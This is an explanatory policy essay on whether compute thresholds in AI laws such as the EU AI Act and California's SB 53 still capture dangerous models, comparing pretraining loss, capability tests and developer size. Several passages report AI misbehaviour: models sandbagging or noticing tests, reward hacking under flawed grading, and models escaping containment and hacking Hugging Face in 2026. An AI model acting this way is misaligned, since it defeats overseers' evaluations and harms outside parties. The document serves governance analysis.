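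Meta's planning shows how precise that knowledge can be. Its Llama Team first trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. From these, the team estimated that the best use of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP was to train a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion text fragments, which is close to what it then did.

The team also used small runs and its older Llama 2 models to forecast the finished model's score on a set of school science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. So developers can predict some abilities before the main run. But a school science score is weak evidence of whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, and Heim and Koessler consider capability forecasts highly unreliable because forecasters disagree so much.

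Knowing early that a model will be covered matters because some harms can occur before release. Release rules don't stop a thief from copying the weights from the training cluster, and the developer's own staff may use the model for months before the public can. A developer that knows its planned run will exceed 10^26 FLOP can secure the cluster from the first day. If the trigger were a test result, the duty to protect the weights would begin only after the model was already worth stealing. The regulator would also be in a weaker position, since it would have to ask a company to shelve a model on which it had already spent tens of millions of dollars.

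### Counting and checking

Training compute is a single quantity, and it doesn't go out of date as benchmarks do when models become too capable for them. Both papers acknowledge that there is no standard way to count it. Heim and Koessler think the details matter little when the compute used in the largest runs is growing fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a regulator looking for the largest runs, but less so for a company at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, where a small change in counting could put it over a 10^26 threshold. Heim and Koessler also advise lawmakers to count "operations" of any kind. The EU threshold covers only floating-point operations, so developers who switched to integer arithmetic could fall outside it.

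For outside checks, both papers suggest using cloud companies, which already record chip-hours to bill their customers. A regulator could work out a run's compute from those records without seeing the model's design or training data. Llama 3.1 405B took about 26 million chip-hours by the figures above, which would be hard to hide in billing records. But Meta trained it on its own machines, so a regulator would have needed Meta's own records or indirect evidence. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals for chips with a built-in way to prove how much computation they had done.

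### Evasion and the small developer

A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a less capable model, which is what the legislature wanted. A capability test is easier to game, because a developer can choose favourable tests or train the model to do badly when tested. But Pistillo and colleagues list several ways to keep the capability and still avoid the compute threshold. A company could combine models that each fall below it, move training to a country with laxer rules, or use less compute in training and more when the model answers questions.

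Better algorithms also let later developers reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, but the threshold still doesn't cover the resulting models.

Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. These figures cover only the computation for the final training run and assume a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they admit is optimistic. At the same rental price, 10^26 operations would cost about $125 million if the chips ran at the speed Meta's achieved. Few universities or start-ups could afford a 10^26 run at either estimate.

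That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, however. The amount of computation a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years. If this trend continues, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost less than $3 million in 2034. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this by covering a newly trained model only if its compute had also cost more than $100 million.

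### A first filter

Since compute is a rough guide to risk, both papers give it a limited role. Heim and Koessler argue that a rough measure can justify duties that are fairly cheap and easy to lift, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, but that expensive, lasting safeguards need a better measure, which for now means tests of what the model can do. They accept a few precautions from the start, such as protecting the weights, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues likewise call the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

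Other laws already use size thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. The threshold helps regulators decide which platforms to examine, though having that many users doesn't show that a platform is harmful.

In the earlier example of ten models, with a round of tests as X, a line at the top seven would send all three dangerous models and four harmless ones to the tests. If the tests were as accurate as before, they would detect two of the dangerous models, miss the third, and raise about one false alarm, so about three of the seven models would need heavy safeguards. A line at the top four would be worse in one respect, because model 7 would never be tested.

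The right threshold depends on which models the regulator most needs to see. When Heim and Koessler wrote in mid-2024, models at the frontier had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU threshold covered a handful of them. The executive order's threshold covered none that a developer had officially reported, so it was aimed at the next generation, whose abilities were hardest to predict. A threshold of 10^24 would have given a wider margin of safety, but developers and regulators would have spent much of their effort on models that probably posed little risk.

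The compute threshold also needs adjusting, and it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since the same ability then takes less compute. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since more small firms can then afford to cross it. Evidence that models of a given size are harmless is another reason to raise it.

Heim and Koessler think the AI Act largely fits their design, provided that its codes of practice vary the safeguards according to test results. They expected that a developer could drop the extra duties if its tests showed no systemic risk. The Commission's later guidelines on rebuttal are stricter than they expected.

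Compute could even help apply a danger clause. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court in a negligence case might treat training compute as one indicator of whether harm was foreseeable. The judge would still decide whether the developer had been careless, but could base part of that decision on a measurable quantity.

### When the number is the prohibition

Some proposals would ban training above a compute threshold. A collection by Pistillo and colleagues includes two from 2023. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested a moratorium on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with an exception for a multinational safety consortium. Nicolas Moës and Frank Ryan of the Future Society, a think tank, proposed prohibiting development above 10^26 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would also cap training at 10^24 FLOP.

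Under a ban, nobody tests the model afterwards to find out whether the proxy was wrong. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also forbid training even some small models. *ÜberWeb* puts the training compute of Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has only 8 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

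Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. A ban at 10^24 does the reverse by combining the strictest possible requirement with a threshold a tenth of the EU's. Whether that is reasonable depends largely on how much one trusts the alternative, which is to use compute as a filter and test the models it selects. Heim and Koessler concede that it is hard to prove a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that a model might deliberately underperform when tested. Anyone who expects the tests to fail, and thinks a single failure could be catastrophic, has reason to accept many needless prohibitions. Someone who trusts the tests more would let Alibaba train its model and then test it.

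## How well does a compute line still pick out dangerous models?

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of capability, and some had used considerably less compute than that. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he concluded that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders had expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26, so if he is right, a leading developer has been building some of the world's most capable models below those thresholds.

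This is one company's account of itself, and in his statement McCandlish named no models and gave no counting method. He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That leaves open how Anthropic counted synthetic data, or the training of a larger model that taught a smaller one. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for efficient training could help the sale. But McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for a stricter threshold, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

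"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53 and require it to publish a safety framework. But the Act's release-report requirement and its definition of catastrophic risk would still not cover any Opus model trained with less.

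Outsiders can't easily tell which side of a compute line a model falls on. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using guesses about Anthropic's hardware and profit margins. After the disclosure, he cut his estimate of the active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, and of the tokens of training text per parameter from 120 to 60. Under the standard formula, the old guesses give 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP and the new ones 7.3 × 10^25. If the new figure is right, a well-informed observer's earlier estimate was about four times too high and put the model on the wrong side of the line.

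### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, as Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reported. McCandlish said in December that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation, according to IT之家. But he says he cannot see other developers' training figures, so he cannot confirm how large OpenAI's models were. California's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, had published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. The governor's announcement of 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments but doesn't mention 10^26.

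The threshold may not have been the only obstacle. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the critical safety incidents under SB 53: unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, and a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury. A break-in at another company that injured nobody might not qualify, even if a model trained with 10^27 FLOP had carried it out. Governor Newsom evidently saw this gap, which a lower compute threshold would not have closed. In his order of September 2026, he asked for ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

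It is also unclear which developers the state's proposals would cover. The governor's announcement promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* refers to major developers of advanced models. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts on them.

### How developers get more from less compute

Developers have four main ways to make a more capable model without using more training compute. The first is better algorithms, which can lower the compute needed for a given result through cleaner data, a better procedure for adjusting parameters, or a design that uses only an eighth of the parameters on each text fragment. Engineers call the saving a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of three, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

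The best outside evidence on the importance of factors other than compute is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October and concluded that the company was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was sure faster growth in compute had not caused this. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but with great uncertainty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can see little of the material behind METR's judgement. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions, saying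 that details of what drives the acceleration could give others a roadmap.

Reinforcement learning can also add a lot of ability for little compute. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. Its developer has it make 10 million attempts at problems, each 20,000 fragments long, which comes to 2 × 10^11 fragments. Generating a fragment takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more, so the total is

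8 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^11) ≈ 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is just over 1 per cent of the pretraining compute. If the developer ran a hundred times as many attempts, reinforcement learning would take more compute than pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compares two OpenAI models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports that the two were equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4o, scored only 137.

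Distillation, in which a larger model helps train a smaller one, can produce a model well below a compute threshold that the larger model exceeded. A report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, claimed that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024, never released it, and used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and grade that model's output. Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this because large models cost more to run. It charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

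The last method is to let a finished model work longer on each question, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 credited this technique with recent gains in capability, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. If a user pays for 100,000 word fragments of reasoning instead of 1,000, the answer takes about a hundred times as much compute and may be much better. None of that compute counts toward the training total, and the user decides how much to use after the developer has submitted its regulatory filings.

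### Hooker's and Caputo's warnings

In a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the thresholds then in force were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed number. Hooker worked at the AI developer Cohere at the time, so she had a professional stake in how governments regulated models, but her examples are easy to check. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B, released the next year, outperformed it with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much.

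This example compares models from different years. When one developer makes several models in the same period with similar methods, those trained with more compute still tend to be more capable, as in the Llama 3.1 family. But a fixed threshold depends on comparisons over time, because the legislature chooses the number in one year and the regulator applies it to models made in later years. The evidence since 2024 supports Hooker on those comparisons.

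Her suggestions included thresholds that adjust to current models and an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk. Either would need much more maintenance than a number in a statute.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that scaling up pretraining might be reaching its limits, partly because good training text was running short. He cited an estimate that the world had about 300 trillion fragments of text, while leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion. If developers turned to reasoning instead, he argued, the EU's 10^25 threshold might not reflect the source of new abilities unless the Commission read "cumulative compute used for training" quite broadly. He also noted that regulators implicitly relied on knowing the few companies worth watching, which would become harder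 if cheaper methods let many more reach the frontier.

Caputo was right about the following year, at least at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi interprets the company's published figures as showing that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later, and that almost all the progress came from later stages. But pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI attributes its steep gains in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

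In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission interpreted "cumulative" compute broadly, including compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning. Caputo's fear of a crowded frontier has only partly come true. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, alarmed Washington in July 2026, but Transformer judged that it still lagged the best American models.

### How fast a fixed line drifts

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP to produce today, and better methods divide that figure by g each year. After t years it takes C/g^t, and the time for the requirement to fall tenfold is

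t = log 10 / log g

This comes to about 2.1 years at 3x a year and about 1.3 years at 6x. The right-hand column below shows how much compute it would take in October 2026 to reach a capability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to fall tenfold | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10^25 |
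| 3x | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4x | 1.7 years | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At 3x a year or faster, a model with that capability would now be below even the EU's threshold.

Estimates of g vary considerably. A 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, put the halving time for language models at about eight months, or 2.8x a year, with a range of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3x to 1.8x a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about 4x a year.

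METR's findings suggest that the rate at the leading laboratories may have risen since. Infobae reports METR's plausible range for Anthropic's speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. A rough calculation can assume that compute had been growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined twelvefold, and that ability rises with the logarithm of the product. For progress to be 1.3 times as fast, combined growth would have to reach 12^1.3, or about 25-fold a year. If compute still grew fourfold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about sixfold. Doubling the pace would require it to grow 36-fold, which is hard to believe. The assumptions may be too simple, or the index may exaggerate progress because it tests tasks that are easy to check, a limitation METR acknowledges.

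These rates may not hold for dangerous capabilities or for small developers. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and nobody has shown that the compute needed to build a model that can help with a pathogen falls at the same rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the estimated gain since 2012 came from improvements that save more compute at larger scales, so a small developer's compute requirements might fall more slowly than the averages suggest.

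The drift also affects outright caps. If the compute needed for a capability falls 3x a year, one that needs 10^26 FLOP today would come within the 10^24 cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty after 4.2 years. At 6x a year, it would take 2.6 years. The commenter backslashN saw the Anthropic disclosure as very bad news for such international agreements, which rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter inferred that secret projects would be easier than the agreements' designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

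### More models above the line

A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many models. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, developers well behind the frontier start to cross it. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, calls this "scope creep". If a company's largest training run uses 10^25 FLOP and that figure grows fourfold a year, the company passes 10^26 in about 20 months, whether or not its models can do anything new.

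GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model that the research group Epoch AI counted above 10^25. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30. That October, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the higher line of 10^26, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to cross it soon.

In their 2025 paper *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated that by the end of 2028 developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with 90 per cent confidence in each range. They also expected each year to add more models than the last. McCandlish's statement doesn't refute a forecast for 2028, but it suggests that some of the models they expected above 10^26 may stay below it because their developers no longer need so much compute.

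Both kinds of drift can happen at once. If a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and the requirement falls threefold each year, a developer can produce it with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A company that trains a model with this capability using 2 × 10^25 FLOP then has no obligations under a 10^26 threshold, while a company that trains a harmless weather model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has to comply. As in the earlier example of ten models, moving the threshold would reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

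### Thresholds relative to the largest run

A law could keep the number of covered models manageable by tying the threshold to the frontier, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If somebody then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that this definition would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

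A threshold that rises with the largest training run would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff who wants to see the newest models. It is much worse at catching models with a particular dangerous capability. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, so does the threshold, while the compute needed for that capability falls threefold. The ratio between the two then grows twelvefold a year, compared with threefold under a fixed threshold. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would no longer be covered by the law because another company had trained a bigger one.

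A relative threshold also depends on the size of the largest run, which its developer usually keeps secret. Unless the regulator collected the figures and published a threshold in advance, companies would not learn that the law covered them until someone else disclosed a run. One very large run could also raise the threshold enough to exempt every smaller competitor.

California has asked its Department of Technology to weigh some of these problems when it advises on SB 53's definitions. The criteria in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* include whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complex the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A fixed compute threshold does well on the first two. It did poorly on the third for Opus 4, though a regulator with access to Anthropic's records could have checked more reliably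 than Nesov did.

### The case for keeping compute

Defenders of compute thresholds can point out that compute still limits who can compete. Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in 2026 that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer. The most dangerous abilities may also still require very large training runs. Nesov argued that if Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods that appeared in 2026 cut the compute needed to a third, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. On those guesses, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be about right for models like Fable, but only until methods improve again.

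The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. McCandlish says that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. By Kumar and Manning's forecast, a tenfold reduction would only about double the number of models covered by the end of 2028. But it would delay the problem by just 2.1 years at 3x a year, or 1.3 years at 6x, so the legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold.

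California's process is slow for that. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the legislature must then pass any change. If that takes a year, nearly half of the 2.1 years will already have passed. Supporters of a narrow law have the same worry. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation argues that the value of SB 53 depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

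Counting every stage of training is sensible, but it wouldn't have made the 10^26 threshold work if Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning. The stages are also becoming harder to tell apart, as OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges. To include distilled models, a law would have to add some of the teacher's training compute to the student's total, or cover distillation from frontier models separately, as New York's first version of the RAISE Act did. A developer that trains on another company's outputs doesn't know the teacher's compute, as it would if it distilled its own large model, and it has reason to deny the distillation. American officials accuse Kimi's developer of distilling another company's model, but nobody outside the developer knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation.

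The reply with the most support is that compute should remain only a first filter, and Heim and Koessler and Pistillo and colleagues claimed no more for it than that. For a first filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than including a safe one, because the regulator may never examine the models left out. That is a reason to set the threshold well below the frontier and to let regulators bring in dangerous models that fall under it, as the European Commission can by designating them. California's regulators have no equivalent power under SB 53.

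## Which other measurable objects could replace compute?

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts how California should govern advanced AI. The following June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorted the thresholds a law could use into four kinds.

| What the threshold measures | Example for AI | Example from another field | When the figure is known |
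|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplace rules exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from some injury records | Before training |
| The cost of making the model | Training compute | The US Clean Air Act requires permits for some plants that emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million | After at least some training |
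| The impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act covers platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to start with the kind of measure that matches the law's aim. A law meant to spare start-ups can use employee counts or revenue, and one meant to prevent misuse can use test results. They then ask when the figure becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. They warn that earlier AI policy in New York showed that a law may achieve little if each company decides whether it is covered.

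A law on training can disregard impact, because nobody can count a model's users before its release. The remaining alternatives to compute are the model's pretraining loss, its tested capability, and the developer's size. Lawmakers have also begun to consider the use of AI to build more capable AI.

### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and one unreleased model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Leading developers had closely guarded these figures. Pachocki proposed that developers use them to set common limits on their models.

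To measure loss, a developer runs the model on text that it did not see in training and records the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next. The loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where N is the number of fragments, p is the probability given to each correct one, and the sum runs over all of them. Perplexity, the term Pachocki uses, is e^L. With natural logarithms, which are the usual choice, a loss of 0.904 means a perplexity of about 2.47. The model is then about as uncertain as if it had to choose between two and a half equally likely fragments each time. A loss of 0.7 brings that down to two.

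Free Press Journal reported that Pachocki linked loss values to particular abilities. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki expects more of them between 0.7 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be.

Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before any of them passes it. For example, they might have to find a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. Further limits would follow. The scheme is voluntary, but a legislature could write it into law.

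Loss has a clear advantage over compute because developers can use compute multipliers to stay under a compute threshold, but not to stay within a limit on loss. According to thezvi, Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, thought loss was a much better guide than compute alone for this reason. Loss is also one link closer to risk in the chain from compute to loss to capability to risk. In the earlier example, where each link had a correlation of 0.8, loss has a correlation of 0.64 with risk, compared with about 0.5 for compute.

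Developers can also forecast a model's loss from small training runs, as Meta forecast the best design for Llama 3.1, and then track it during the main run. If it approaches the limit, they can stop training.

Outsiders can check the figure if they have the pretrained model and a suitable test text. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text. The two figures are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments. Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's curve, but he measured loss on different data and in different units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves can be compared.

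Reporting loss in bits per byte, as Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested, would easily fix part of this problem. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so a developer can raise its loss per fragment by cutting the text into longer ones. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.90 on fragments that average 4 bytes, and another has 0.95 on fragments that average 4.4 bytes. Dividing each loss by the average fragment length and by ln 2 gives 0.325 and 0.311 bits per byte, so the second model is the better predictor. A regulator would still need a shared test text that developers couldn't see in advance and that was large enough to give a steady result. OpenAI admits that its own test set is small.

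A developer trying to stay within a limit would want its loss to look high, the opposite of the usual cheating on tests. It could leave material like the test text out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. It could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and get the remaining ability from reinforcement learning. That wouldn't be cheating, since pretraining loss doesn't measure that stage.

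This is Kaplan's main objection, and his comparison of GPT-4o and o1 was one example of it. IT之家 gives the losses and index scores for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, but both o1 and o3 were more capable. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

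Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining alone could make models less safe, because developers would rely more on reinforcement learning. If the grading in that stage is flawed, a model can learn to raise its score without doing the task. He points out that Anthropic's automated tests found less misaligned behaviour in its larger pretrained models, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But he concedes that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested, which could explain some of the improvement. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because its unreleased November model had a sharply lower loss than its predecessors and a limit might soon restrict the company.

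Pachocki can reply that he never proposed relying on loss alone. He also thinks that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining and that later stages only bring it out. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and it began to get groundbreaking answers after switching to a model with a loss of about 0.76. thezvi doubts that this shows cause and effect, because almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

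A legislature would have particular trouble choosing a loss limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting advanced AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A statutory limit of 0.7 would therefore be a precaution against abilities that nobody can yet name. The figures support a more modest rule, under which a low loss triggers a review even if the model's compute is below the threshold. The law would then cover efficient pretraining, but it would still need something else to cover a model like o3.

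### Tested capability

The obvious alternative is to test the finished model. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes this from a risk threshold, which sets how likely a harm of a given size is allowed to be.

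Older industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues think risk would be the ideal trigger if anyone could estimate it reliably. Since nobody can, they recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

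Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. Twenty groups try each year, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success without AI. If p is a group's chance with the model's help, the added risk is about

20 × (p − 0.0001)

This stays within the limit if p is at most 0.00015, so the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most half. If safeguards stop nine in ten groups from using the model, only two groups get its help, and p can rise to 0.0006, six times the original chance. The capability threshold and the safeguards therefore have to be chosen together.

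The weak point is the number of groups, which the regulator cannot learn by testing the model. If 200 groups try instead of 20, the model can be allowed to raise each group's chance by only 5 per cent before safeguards. Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues would use risk estimates to help set a capability threshold, but not as the sole basis for it. They also warn that a company has an incentive to produce a low estimate if its permission to release a model depends on one. However, a risk limit set in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that any risk its new model poses is acceptable.

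Timing is the bigger difficulty for a law on training, because a test needs a model that is at least partly trained. Developers could pause the run at intervals to test the model, but if it passes at 5 × 10^25 FLOP and fails at 10^26, it may have had the dangerous ability for weeks before the second test. Tests during pretraining would also miss what the model learns later from reinforcement learning.

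One way around this is to base the trigger on the developer's previous model. A company whose latest model had crossed the capability threshold would know before starting its next training run that it had to secure its machines and assess the risks from the first day. The rule would miss a newcomer whose first large model was dangerous, so it would also need a compute or spending threshold.

Outsiders with access to a model can repeat the tests, which Bommasani and colleagues count as an advantage over compute. But a repeated test can be wrong in the same way as the original. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that a model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, according to iDNES.cz's *Naše technologie je pro lidstvo existenční riziko. Společnost Anthropic míří na burzu*. The results can then understate the danger even if the developer is honest.

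Kaplan's list of alternatives to a loss limit includes the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured after all training is complete. The index responds to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models.

However, the index has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not represent the same gain in ability as the step from 115 to 130. This matters less for a threshold, which only requires models to be ranked correctly, than for a limit on annual gains of, say, ten points. Uncertainty in the scores is still a problem for a threshold. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval of 151.5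 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, a court could not reliably decide whether the model exceeded it.

A general index is also a poor measure of particular dangers. A model could score well on mathematics and programming without being much help to someone making a weapon, while a specialised biological model might score badly overall. Tests aimed at the harm itself would be better, but Bommasani and colleagues don't settle which of these tests are reliable enough to base legal duties on.

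### The developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a frontier AI statute should cover the large companies at the frontier, which they count as five to ten firms in the United States. They suggest basing the trigger on a company's total annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, rather than on any property of a model. They take no position on how strict the duties should be.

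Their case starts with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A threshold based on the company would have covered OpenAI and all its models, whatever their size. It would also cover the Claude models that, by McCandlish's account, Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

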